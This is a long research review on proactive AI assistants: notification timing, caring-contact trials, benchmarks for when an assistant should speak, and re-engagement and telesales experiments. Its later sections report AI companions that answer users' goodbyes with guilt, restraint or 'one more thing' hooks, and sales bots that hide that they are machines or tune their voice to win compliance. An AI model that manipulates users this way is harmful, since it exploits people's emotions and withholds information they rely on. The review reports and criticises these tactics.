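Other researchers have changed how people receive all their phone notifications. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 people to get their notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. People who got three batches a day felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones, and were in a better mood, than people who got their notifications as usual.

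People who got no notifications had few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and more fear of missing out. This fits Iqbal and Horvitz's finding about email alerts. People who get a batch at a known time know when news will come, while people who get no notifications have to check for it. Turning notifications off is still popular advice, but *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a preregistered trial of it with 205 people, begins by noting that there is little evidence for it.

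The drawbacks of silencing notifications in Fitz's trial don't transfer directly to AI assistants. The participants lost notice of messages from friends, family and colleagues. Someone who silences only an assistant's suggestions loses much less, and has no reason to fear missing a friendly check-in from a program. The result does support delivering an assistant's non-urgent notices in a few batches at fixed times, as the daily briefings from OpenAI and Google do, and sending only urgent ones, such as a cancelled flight, immediately.

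### When people make the check-in

The best case for contacting people unprompted comes from suicide prevention. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Jerome Motto was concerned about patients who left hospital after a suicidal crisis and then dropped out of care. His team approached 3,005 patients thirty days after discharge, found 843 who had refused further treatment, and randomly assigned them to receive letters or no letters (Motto and Bostrom, 2001, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*).

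The letters were short. The Mental Elf, a site that discusses mental health research, quotes one line, "We hope things are going well for you", and notes that the letters offered no therapy and required no reply. According to the researchers' summary of the trial, *Post-Crisis Suicide Prevention Without Therapy*, the group that received letters had a lower suicide rate in each of the five years they were sent. After the letters stopped, the rates in the two groups converged.

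This is evidence for the argument from unmet need. The recipients had turned down help, so a service that waited for requests would never have reached them, and a short letter was little burden to those it didn't help. But the letters were very different from a companion chatbot's check-ins. They came from a hospital that had treated the patient and had nothing to sell, and recipients could ignore them without rejecting anyone.

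Later trials have given mixed results. In one trial on the same model, American military personnel received supportive text messages. According to the Military Suicide Research Consortium, the messages lowered the odds of reporting any suicidal thoughts during follow-up by 44% and of a suicide attempt by 48%, compared with standard care. But a large trial with veterans who had called a crisis line found that a year of letters did not reduce suicide attempts, according to the University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis*. The letters did lead more veterans to use mental health services.

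Deaths are harder still to study, because they are rare even in high-risk groups. *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2020) reports a trial in which 1,318 psychiatric inpatients were randomised to usual care or to thirteen emails over two years. Ten people in the email group died, three of them by suicide, and fourteen died in the usual-care group. Those numbers are too small to show whether the emails prevented any deaths. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, still counts caring contacts among the few approaches that have shown an effect on suicide deaths. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students*, published in September 2026, describes some evidence of fewer self-reported attempts over one year, but mixed evidence on deaths and on hospital visits after self-harm.

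These programmes send few messages. In *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth*, a 2025 trial protocol, young people receive 28 to 30 texts over a year. The texts come daily for three days, then weekly, then every two weeks, then monthly, with a few extra for birthdays, holidays and anniversaries. A companion app that writes once a day would send that many in a month, so these trials don't measure the effect of its schedule.

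Some evidence also supports phone calls made by people. In a randomised trial of 240 older adults who received services through a Meals on Wheels organisation, calls from lay people with brief training in empathetic conversation reduced loneliness, depression and anxiety within four weeks. Psychiatric News covered a trial from February 2026 in which lay counsellors, some of them older people themselves, reduced older adults' loneliness with phone sessions on mindfulness and on planning rewarding activities. For patients leaving hospital, *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* describes a quasi-randomised trial from March 2026, in which allocation was not fully random. Its researchers regard the results as strong evidence for follow-up calls. They suggest using AI to choose which patients to call and to help nurses during the call, so a person would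 still do the talking.

### When an AI system makes the call

Controlled trials of AI check-ins are scarce, and the ones below tested the calls as part of a larger package. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, randomised 103 patients of an Australian hospital who had this heart rhythm disorder. 82 were to receive seven automated check-ins over six months about their symptoms and medication, with links to a website, while 21 got usual care. If a patient gave a worrying answer, a researcher phoned within 24 to 48 hours.

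Quality of life, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 69.9 to 79.9 in the group that received calls and from 70.3 to 74.9 in the control group. The adjusted difference was 2.08 points (confidence interval −7.79 to 11.96), so the calls could have helped a good deal or done some harm. The researchers had wanted 385 patients, but another company bought their technology supplier in 2021, the calls stopped, and many patients got the remaining check-ins as online surveys. Patients completed four of the seven check-ins on average and rated 88% of those as useful, a figure that excludes the check-ins they didn't answer.

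The technology was also old by the time the results came out. The system recognised speech and then followed a decision tree, so the trial provides little evidence about current language models that can answer unexpected questions.

A larger trial, *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, appeared in August 2026 and had a clearer result. In the AI-supported programme, 86.4% of patients returned for an outpatient visit, compared with 72.6% in the control group. Adverse clinical events were about equally common in both groups. The system attempted 5,498 voice calls and connected 2,720 (49.5%). The calls were only one part of the programme, so it is unknown how much of the difference in return visits they caused. In an exploratory analysis, LDL cholesterol fell most among patients who both returned to the clinic and completed questionnaires,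 but these may simply have been the patients who took the best care of themselves.

The remaining studies mostly show that AI calls are feasible. *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices* (Noufi and Ravi, 2026) tested weekly AI calls in a synthetic copy of a voice the listener knew. Loneliness did not change significantly, and there was no control group. Participants' discomfort centred on whose voice it was, an issue for which users' own accounts are as relevant as trials. *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025) enrolled 28 of the 33 residents approached, most of whom lived in care facilities, which at least suggests that many older people will try such calls.

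In *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, a case study in the Netherlands, an automated caller correctly identified 41% of patients as having no clinical concerns one week after cataract surgery. Staff might not need to ring these patients, which could free clinicians for those who need them, but the study did not randomise anyone to a human call instead. Evidence from randomised trials is also limited in dementia care. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a review from July 2026, covers 40 studies of conversational AI, of which 8 were randomised, and none of those 8 had an overall low risk of bias.

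### Longer effects and people outside the trials

Most of these trials measure what happens within an hour or a day of a message. Each prompt that gets someone to open an app would count as a success, even if a year of such prompts left them relying on it. A year-long trial of HeartSteps, whose protocol is *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, should show more about how effects change over time, although its outcome is still physical activity.

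Deactivation experiments instead pay existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid 625 Americans to give up AI for two weeks, or for one day in the control group. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction, even though participants mostly used AI for practical tasks and only 3.2% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. The researchers think that assistants may displace chances for human contact.

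The experiment removed all use of AI, so it can't show what unprompted messages add. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has the opposite limitation. Participants followed the researchers' instructions to chat with the companion Replika every day for 21 days, while the control group played word games. Those instructions took the place of unprompted messages from the app. A direct test would randomise for several months whether an assistant may start conversations, and measure loneliness, time spent with other people and use of the product. Companies could run it with the same software they would need for a random audit of their messages.

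These trials include only people who enrolled. When Bidargaddi and colleagues began, 3,300 people had the JOOL app on their phones, but 2,045 of them (62%) could not take part because they had not enabled notifications. About 40% of eligible Drink Less users declined to join that app's trial. The measured effects therefore describe people who had already agreed to some contact, and they probably overstate how welcome a message would be to everyone else. They apply even less to strangers on a sales list, who never chose the app, the hospital or the study.

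## Experiments with AI assistants that speak first

Most of the trials above randomized whether a person got a message. An assistant in everyday use needs another way to decide whether to send one, and researchers have built many tests of how well AI models make that decision. The tests mostly involve group chats, meetings, programming and writing, where an assistant can follow what people are doing and has many chances to speak.

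### How a system chooses silence

Developers train chat models to answer every message, so they have to add the option to stay silent. For *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 simply write the next message in group discussions, and it spoke at every point their reference labels marked for silence.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model, after each event, whether it should say something now. Yang and colleagues' system, also called ProACT, splits that question into steps. The model first looks for one of eight kinds of problem in the discussion, such as a forgotten constraint or an argument that keeps repeating. If it finds none, or if the participants are already resolving it, the system stays silent. Otherwise, the model gets short instructions for that kind of problem and writes a brief message to the group. With these steps, GPT-5.4 spoke at 39% of the moments marked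 for silence.

Program code can also make the final decision about whether to speak. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice agent that sits in on meetings about a document it has read. On every turn, one model call checks whether the speakers have misstated or are missing a fact in the document, and another checks whether they have since put it right. The code keeps a list of open problems and lets the agent speak only when the model has flagged the same problem twice and nobody has resolved it, which gives people a chance to correct themselves. Without the wait for a second flag and the check for corrections, the agent cut in first in 80% of the cases where the speakers were going to correct themselves.

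Other gates apply a threshold like the one in Horvitz's theory. The gate in *PRISM* (2026) compares the estimated chance that the user will accept help with a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely the user is to need help and on how harmful false alarms are relative to misses. In tests, the gate reduced false alarms without missing more chances to help.

A model can also learn from examples when to offer help. Real records of people accepting and refusing help are scarce and private, so Xuan, Wu and colleagues simulated 1,000 adults from profiles based on US census statistics (*After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, 2026). GPT-4.1 planned a week of activities for each persona. An assistant offered help at points during that week, and the simulated user said whether the help was welcome and how the assistant should have offered it. The researchers used about 100,000 such examples to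 train a model small enough to run on a phone.

Their system then adapts to each user without retraining. It compares the model's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, for suggestions that the user rejected and for the user's descriptions of something better. For each kind of preference *k*, such as timing or tone, it stores the average difference *v*ₖ and adds it to the activations *h* when the model next writes:

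*h*′ = *h* + Σ *α*ₖ*v*ₖ

The strength *α*ₖ grows when the user keeps objecting and fades when the objections stop.

### Scoring missed chances and interruptions

Precision and recall measure how well a system chooses when to speak. Precision is the share of its messages that people needed, so low precision means unwanted interruptions. Recall is how often the system spoke when a message was needed, so it falls when the system misses chances to speak.

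Oh and colleagues generated discussions of 180 research papers and planted problems at known places. In 2,520 cases the speakers left a question open or a false claim uncorrected, so the assistant, Jarvis, was supposed to speak. In another 1,440 the speakers solved the problem themselves, so it was supposed to stay silent. The table compares Jarvis with two trivial rules.

| Rule | Spoke when needed | Spoke when not needed | Missed | Precision | Recall |
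|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis | 2,185 | about 43 | 335 | 98% | 87% |
| Always speak | 2,520 | 1,440 | 0 | 64% | 100% |
| Never speak | 0 | 0 | 2,520 | undefined | 0% |

The figures for Jarvis flatter it a little, because Oh and colleagues counted separately any interruption that came before the speakers had corrected themselves.

Recall alone is a poor measure, since a system that always speaks gets a perfect score. The usual combined score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Always speaking still has an F1 of 0.78, against 0.92 for Jarvis.

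Researchers also use "false alarm" in different senses. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) says that on the benchmark ProactiveBench it means the share of messages that were unwanted. *ProEvent* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of moments needing no action at which the system acted anyway. A system that always speaks scores 36% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

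Precision also depends on how often people need help. Suppose a system sends a message at 87% of the moments that call for one and at 3% of those that don't. If half of all moments call for a message, its precision is 97%. If one in a hundred does, its precision falls to 23%, although the system hasn't changed. At the same 3% rate, an assistant that wakes on a heartbeat 48 times a day would send about ten needless messages a week. Researchers should therefore first report how often help was needed, as the survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends, and then count false interventions per hour.

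A growing memory makes this harder, because each stored note is another chance for a false match. If each note has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeming relevant by mistake at any given moment, and these errors are independent, a system with 100 notes will have a false alarm about 10% of the time, and one with 1,000 notes about 63% of the time. Requiring a closer match reduces false alarms but misses more of the real matches. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) analyses this trade-off.

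### From ProactiveBench to people's own judgments

ProactiveBench, from 2024, used a model trained on people's accept-or-reject decisions to judge whether each suggestion, or each silence, was right. Models at the time spoke almost constantly. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had a recall of 98% and a precision of 48%. One model trained specially for the task reached 100% recall and 50% precision and, judging by its accuracy score, stayed silent at fewer than 2% of events. Adding a separate trigger to decide when to wake the language model raised the precision of Llama 3.1 8B from 38% to 57% and lowered its recall by less than two percentage points.

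These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the grader was a model predicting what people would accept. Newer benchmarks have firmer standards. Some use planted problems with known answers, as Oh and colleagues did. *HALO* (2026) requires every scenario to include a point when acting would be too early and a later point when it would be too late.

The most direct evidence on timing comes from PITCH, a benchmark for which Wang and colleagues asked the people in a conversation when they would have wanted a message. In groups of two to four, 89 participants held 35 typed conversations to plan a trip or event or discuss a research question. They then wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped. For each message, group members marked the best turn and the range of acceptable turns, or said it should not appear at all. Because the messages were fixed,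 the benchmark tests only when a model would send them.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models. When the models could read the whole conversation first, they placed 57.8% of the messages at a turn that at least one participant had called ideal. When they saw one turn at a time and had to commit, as a live assistant must, the figure fell to 19.0%. Seeing five turns ahead raised it only to 22.4%. The typical mistake was to speak too soon, with 46.4% of live placements coming before any participant's acceptable range had begun and only 1.0% coming after every range had ended. Testing an assistant only on finished transcripts would therefore make its timing look much better than it is.

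The live task is hard for people too. Outsiders who read the conversations turn by turn chose an ideal turn 23.7% of the time, compared with 3.7% for random placement, and chose one too early in 39.7% of cases. They did only modestly better than the models, so much of the difficulty probably lies in predicting where a conversation will go.

All the participants chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages, and after seeing one another's choices, they kept 85% of the ideal turns they reconsidered. They agreed more about which turns were acceptable. At least one turn suited everyone for 77% of messages, but this shared range was typically only three turns long. Even a well-timed message in a group will therefore often miss someone's ideal turn. Participants made these judgments after the conversations had ended, so the judgments can't show whether a message would have improved the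 discussion.

Models speak too readily when working with video as well as text. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests whether models watching first-person video notice when something they saw earlier becomes relevant. Recall reached 79.5%, but precision was almost always below 10%, and the best F1 score was 19%.

### Groups and simulated users

ProACT's benchmark has 3,244 moments from software discussions, meeting transcripts and synthetic chats. Half are labelled as moments to speak and half as moments to stay silent. Language models assigned the labels, and two doctoral students reviewed the doubtful cases. At the moments marked for silence, another model rated GPT-5.4's behaviour acceptable 65.2% of the time when GPT-5.4 simply replied and 89.6% of the time with ProACT.

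But the judge often contradicted the labels. The 65.2% consists entirely of replies at moments when the labels called for silence, and the judge also accepted 83.5% of ProACT's silences at moments marked for speaking. Yang and colleagues plausibly argue that people were already fixing the problem in many of these cases. But the size of the improvement still depends on whether the labels or the judge is right, which only a study with participants could settle.

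Oh and colleagues ran an experiment in which 23 people discussed research papers with an AI assistant, Jarvis, in 14 video meetings of about an hour. A researcher led each meeting and made deliberate mistakes. Jarvis spoke unprompted 164 times, 85% of them within two turns of the problem it was responding to, and only one of its statements was plainly wrong. It acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors, and participants caught another ten before it did.

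In one part of each meeting, Jarvis spoke as soon as it found a pause. In the next, it raised a virtual hand and waited for someone to call on it. Participants rated the raised hand 4.70 out of 5 for not intruding, compared with 3.57 for direct speech. Ten preferred the raised hand, five preferred direct speech, and eight said it depended. Everyone tried the two versions in the same order, so growing used to Jarvis may explain part of the difference in ratings. Still, the raised hand addresses the earlier objection that an unprompted question interrupts as much as the help would, because it is silent and people can ignore it. It also caused delays, with one wait in ten lasting more than 50 seconds.

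Testing with simulated users is cheaper than testing in meetings, but the results depend heavily on the simulator. Xuan and colleagues measured timing as the share of moments at which the assistant and the simulated user agreed on whether it should speak. Training raised this score from 0.14 to 0.82. But always doing the opposite of the untrained model would have scored 0.86, which suggests that one answer was usually right and that training partly taught the model which one. The score was 0.88 when GPT-4.1, which had also helped create the training data, played the users, but 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 with Llama 3.1 70B. Raising the number of personas from 100 to 1,000 did not improve timing further.

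Xuan and colleagues also showed 34 people illustrated everyday scenes, each with two possible responses from an assistant. Participants chose the personalised response in 62% of comparisons, but it was personalised to fictional personas they knew nothing about, so the result shows little about learning a real person's wishes. In a second experiment, the same people gave feedback over ten interactions. Those whose assistant adapted to the feedback reported more trust and comfort than those whose assistant stayed the same, but each group had only about eleven people.

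### Help with programming and writing

The clearest evidence that assistants can improve people's work by speaking first comes from programming. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chat assistant with versions that also offered unprompted suggestions, each shown as a one-sentence summary that the programmer could expand. Participants completed 12–18% more tasks with the proactive versions. But when the assistant made suggestions more often, the share of participants who preferred it to the ordinary one fell by half, even though they still got more done.

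In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 people program with three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second also started conversations and edited code at the boundaries between tasks. The third did the same, but showed its position and activity with a visible cursor and could attach discussions to particular lines. Speaking first reduced the time people needed to understand the assistant's responses, but it also disrupted their work and left them less sure what the AI was doing. The visible cursor and attached discussions reduced both problems. Some participants felt that they understood their own code less well, but the sessions were too short to measure this effect.

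The best-supported timing rule is to wait until the user has finished something. In a five-day field study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), an assistant offered programmers help 229 times, after they made an unclear request, declined an edit, or saved a finished set of changes. They were more receptive after finishing, which matches what Iqbal and Bailey found with news articles and editing tasks. The number of active users fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Response rates stayed stable, but users who found the interruptions tiresome may have stopped taking part.

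Writing has fewer clear boundaries. For *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor to use for a week. Participants created their own AI "partners", such as one that suggested evidence, and chose when each could step in. After a trigger, a model processed the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing to determine whether any partner should offer something. If so, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

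The editor showed 1,100 tags in 66 sessions, about one a minute. Writers ignored 58% of them, and the rate depended on the trigger.

| Trigger | Tags shown | Ignored | Opened and read | Asked AI to edit the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in typing | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selecting text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

A pause in writing is a poor signal that an assistant should speak, because the writer may be stuck or may be thinking well. Selecting a passage is a better signal, probably because it is close to a request. The end of a sentence is a boundary in the text, but the writer's thought may continue past it.

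An ignored tag wasn't necessarily a failure. Participants rated the system's helpfulness 8.1 out of 10, and several liked being able to dismiss a tag by typing on. Xuan and colleagues' method would treat each ignored suggestion as evidence that the assistant had misjudged the user, so in an editor like this one it would have learned from 641 such "mistakes", many of which hardly inconvenienced the writers. The ratings also have limits, because the participants were regular AI users who received $140 and had agreed to complete at least four sessions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether anyone wrote better.

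### Beyond the task at hand

These studies lasted between an hour and a week, too short to show whether people come to depend on the help or get tired of it. The users were already working with the tool, and the assistant could see the draft, code or conversation and make suggestions about it. An assistant deciding whether to message someone at dinner has far less information, and a phone notification is harder to ignore than a fading tag in a side panel. The results therefore support suggestions within a task but are weak evidence for check-ins, and none of the studies tested re-engagement messages or cold outreach.

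Timing scores also don't measure whether a suggestion serves the user. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a study with simulated users, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that service providers can bias what a proactive agent suggests.

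## Experiments with messages meant to retain or sell

Companies and business schools have studied re-engagement messages and outbound calls, which the assistant studies left out. These experiments often have very large samples, because the firms already send the notifications or make the calls and only have to randomise them. They usually measure outcomes that matter to the sender, such as lessons completed, minutes spent in an app, purchases and repayments.

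### How Duolingo picks a reminder

The language-learning app Duolingo sends its users daily practice reminders. According to Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme*, the company used to pick each one at random from a pool of prewritten texts, then switched to a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among the same options and gradually favours those that work best. Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described the method in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020), and Duolingo Research has released the data behind it, about 200 million reminders sent over 35 days. The algorithm scores a reminder 1 if the learner completes a lesson within two hours of it, and 0 otherwise.

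Counting completed lessons alone would give some templates an unfair advantage. A text about a long streak of daily practice goes only to people with long streaks, and many of them would practise that day anyway. The algorithm therefore compares each template only with others that the same learners could have received:

*s* = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the share of learners who complete a lesson after getting the template, and μ⁻ is the share among learners who were eligible for it but got a different one.

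Templates also wear out. Duolingo's data showed that a new message works better than one the learner has seen recently, so the algorithm subtracts a penalty that fades with time:

*s*\* = *s* − γ · 0.5^(*d*/*h*)

Here *d* is the number of days since this learner last got the template, γ is the penalty for an immediate repeat, and *h* is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. Duolingo took the shape of the curve from its own model of how people forget vocabulary.

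Here is a case with invented numbers. After template A, 20.6% of learners practise, compared with 20% of similar learners who got something else, so its score is 0.006/0.2 = 0.03. Template B scores 0.02. Let γ be 0.02 and *h* ten days. For a learner who got A yesterday and B twenty days ago, the adjusted scores are

A: 0.03 − 0.02 · 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.011

B: 0.02 − 0.02 · 0.5^(20/10) = 0.015

B now ranks first, although A is better on average. If the learner gets B today, A will rank first again tomorrow. The algorithm makes the final choice at random, weighted towards high scores, so it keeps collecting evidence on the weaker templates.

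In a live test, the algorithm increased daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2% over an already strong baseline. For an app with a million daily users, a 0.5% increase would mean 5,000 more people a day. Users signed up to learn a language, so a completed lesson is closer to what they want than an opened app.

The formula includes only one burden on the user, the tedium of seeing the same words again, and only because it makes a lesson less likely. Annoyance that doesn't change behaviour doesn't affect the score. Duolingo jokes in its own post that most people have swiped away a reminder and felt a bit guilty, but a template that prompts lessons through guilt scores as well as one that prompts as many through encouragement. The algorithm also compares messages only with other messages, so it never estimates *G*, the term in Horvitz's rule for the gain over sending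 nothing.

### Deciding whether to send at all

O'Brien, Wu and colleagues at Twitter point out in *Is now a good time?* that too many notifications may make users turn them off. They used reinforcement learning, a family of methods that choose actions for their long-run reward, to decide when to send one.

In a production experiment on Twitter, the method improved user retention. It includes the term *F* from the decision rule, the value that later messages lose because of this one, but measures it as value to the company. By that measure, nothing is lost when a user finds the alerts irritating but leaves them on, or wants to stop them but can't find the setting. Limiting messages this way protects people from annoyance roughly in proportion to how readily they leave.

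### Notifications written by language models

Duolingo's bandit works because very many learners get the same sentence, which gives each template a record of results. When a language model writes a new sentence for every person, no sentence has past results, so a company has to score features of the message, such as its tone or opening hook, or train a model to predict who will respond.

*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes what such messages need in different industries. Novelty is critical on social media, where users get many notifications a day. Online shops depend on persuasive framing. In food delivery, the facts matter most because a false claim about availability or delivery time does lasting damage to trust. The timing must also be right, since even a well-written dinner suggestion is useless at six in the morning.

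A false delivery time leads to complaints, which give the company a reason to fix the problem, but emotional pressure rarely prompts such a clear complaint. A company that optimises its messages for responses could therefore end up using pressure without anyone having decided to. The best evidence on how well pressure works comes from companion apps.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user says goodbye. They first found that 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data contained a farewell, rising to more than half of the longest conversations. Unlike closing a browser tab, a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

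The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular apps. To simulate a user, they had GPT-4o write four friendly messages, then sent a standard goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people independently coded each reply. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

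The paper's main figure, 37%, is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, 374 of the 1,200 replies (31%) were manipulative. Neither figure is an estimate of how often actual users get such replies, because the sample gives each app equal weight and every conversation was short. But the manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

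De Freitas and colleagues sorted the replies into six tactics. The abstract refers to four preregistered experiments, but the paper describes three randomized experiments, with 3,458 American adults in total. The table combines the app data with results from two of these experiments. Some replies in the apps used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Tactic | Example of the reply tested | Share of manipulative replies in apps | Seconds spent after goodbye | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
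|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
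| Ignoring the goodbye | not tested | 3% | – | – | – |

The middle columns come from an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. They then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies chosen at random, and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, with statistically significant differences in time, messages and words. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to fourteenfold, though the average message counts, 3.6 against 0.23, differ by a factor of nearly sixteen. The strongest tactic kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

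Questionnaires after the chat linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger. Curiosity played a role when the companion hinted that it had something to tell, while anger led people to send a few more messages but not to stay longer. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than for the effect itself, because the researchers randomised the replies and not the feelings. However, their reading of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply supports these explanations. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite. One person who had just been told they couldn't go offered to come back after eight that evening.

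These polite answers support the theoretical concern that a system may mistake courtesy for interest. A company that measured success by the number of messages would count each of these conversations as a success.

The next experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the effect depends on a relationship with the companion. Participants chatted for five or fifteen minutes before saying goodbye, and the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both. After the longer chat, it raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed the same. Fifteen minutes is still very short, so the experiment can't show how the tactics affect somebody who has talked to the same companion for a year.

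The last experiment tested how such replies affect users' view of the firm. In it, 1,137 people read a single exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it and to speak badly of it, and whether the company should be liable or deserved to be sued. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect worsened all of these ratings. Pressure to respond increased the intention to quit and to criticise, while replies suggesting the user was leaving too soon affected only perceived liability. The fear-of-missing-out reply did not measurably worsen any of the ratings, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

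The most effective tactic was therefore also the one that harmed the firm least. People who repeatedly fall for "one more thing" may come to resent it, but nobody in these experiments saw it more than once. On this evidence, concern for its reputation would discourage a company from using the crude tactics but not the subtle one.

The user has just written to the companion, so these replies are not unprompted contact, but they are relevant to re-engagement messages by analogy. A notification sent three days later has the same aim and could use the same hook, which a companion with a stored memory of the user could make more specific. The effect could well be smaller, because a user in the middle of a conversation may feel obliged to answer, while a notification is easy to ignore without rudeness. On the other hand, an app can send a notification every day but gets only one reply to each goodbye.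 A trial that randomised "I have something to tell you" against a plain reminder, and later asked users whether they were glad to have come back, would be better evidence than this analogy.

### Selling by phone

Phone calls impose a burden that notifications don't, since the recipient must pick up to find out who is calling. The experiments on calls have an advantage over the health trials because firms mostly randomised people they were going to call anyway, so the results include people who would never have volunteered for a study.

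*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), the best-known of these experiments, predates today's language models. It used data on more than 6,200 customers whom a company had randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human worker for a highly structured sales call offering a loan renewal. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

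Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias against machines, because the same bot performed competently when people did not know it was a bot. They suggest disclosing later in the call as one way for sellers to overcome the bias. But some people may not want to discuss a loan with a machine, and late disclosure means they find out only after they have spent time on the call. If a customer would not have taken the loan had they known a machine was calling, the sale is weak evidence that they wanted it.

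A more recent experiment suggests a smaller penalty. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers on the Chinese platform YunYou Freight to different versions of a call from an automated dispatcher. Disclosure at the start reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from 2019, because the drivers were being offered work and because responding is easier than buying. Luo and colleagues found that experience with AI reduced the effect of disclosure, which gives some reason to expect the penalty to shrink as people get used to such calls.

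Xu and colleagues also gave the voice filler words and interjections, such as "um". These raised the response probability by 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9% and the intention to accept an order by 10.1%, and outcomes still improved when the bot disclosed its identity. Drivers were also more willing to share information with the humanised voice. The platform can use such a voice to offset the losses caused by disclosure. The benefit to drivers is less clear, because a voice designed to sound human may weaken the information that disclosure provides. Laws that require a caller to say it is a machine don't necessarily address how human it may sound afterwards.

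Explaining why an AI is calling may be a more honest remedy. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial, *Justification for AI Use*, in which a language-model agent would phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence on why an AI was calling, for instance that it could offer an earlier date. The registration lists no results, but the design tests a reason that could matter to the person called.

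Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the sound and form of the pitch in five field experiments with 123,946 outbound calls, reported in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*. They found no voice that worked best everywhere. Statements did better than questions, and gentle or stern tones did better than flirtatious ones. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and the day of the week. Firms that apply these findings would choose a voice for each recipient according to what makes that kind of person comply, and the recipient would have no way of noticing.

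A recorded message can be more persuasive than a conversation. In a field experiment with 90,000 people, *Monologue vs. Dialogue* compared telemarketing calls that played a fixed message with calls in which an AI system could converse. The recording got an 18.43% higher response rate, though this may reflect the conversational systems of the time as much as the format.

*Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes how to build an AI caller from recordings of human agents. Among the reasons it lists for starting with telesales are that the results are measurable, the potential return is high and the calls are less emotionally charged than billing disputes.

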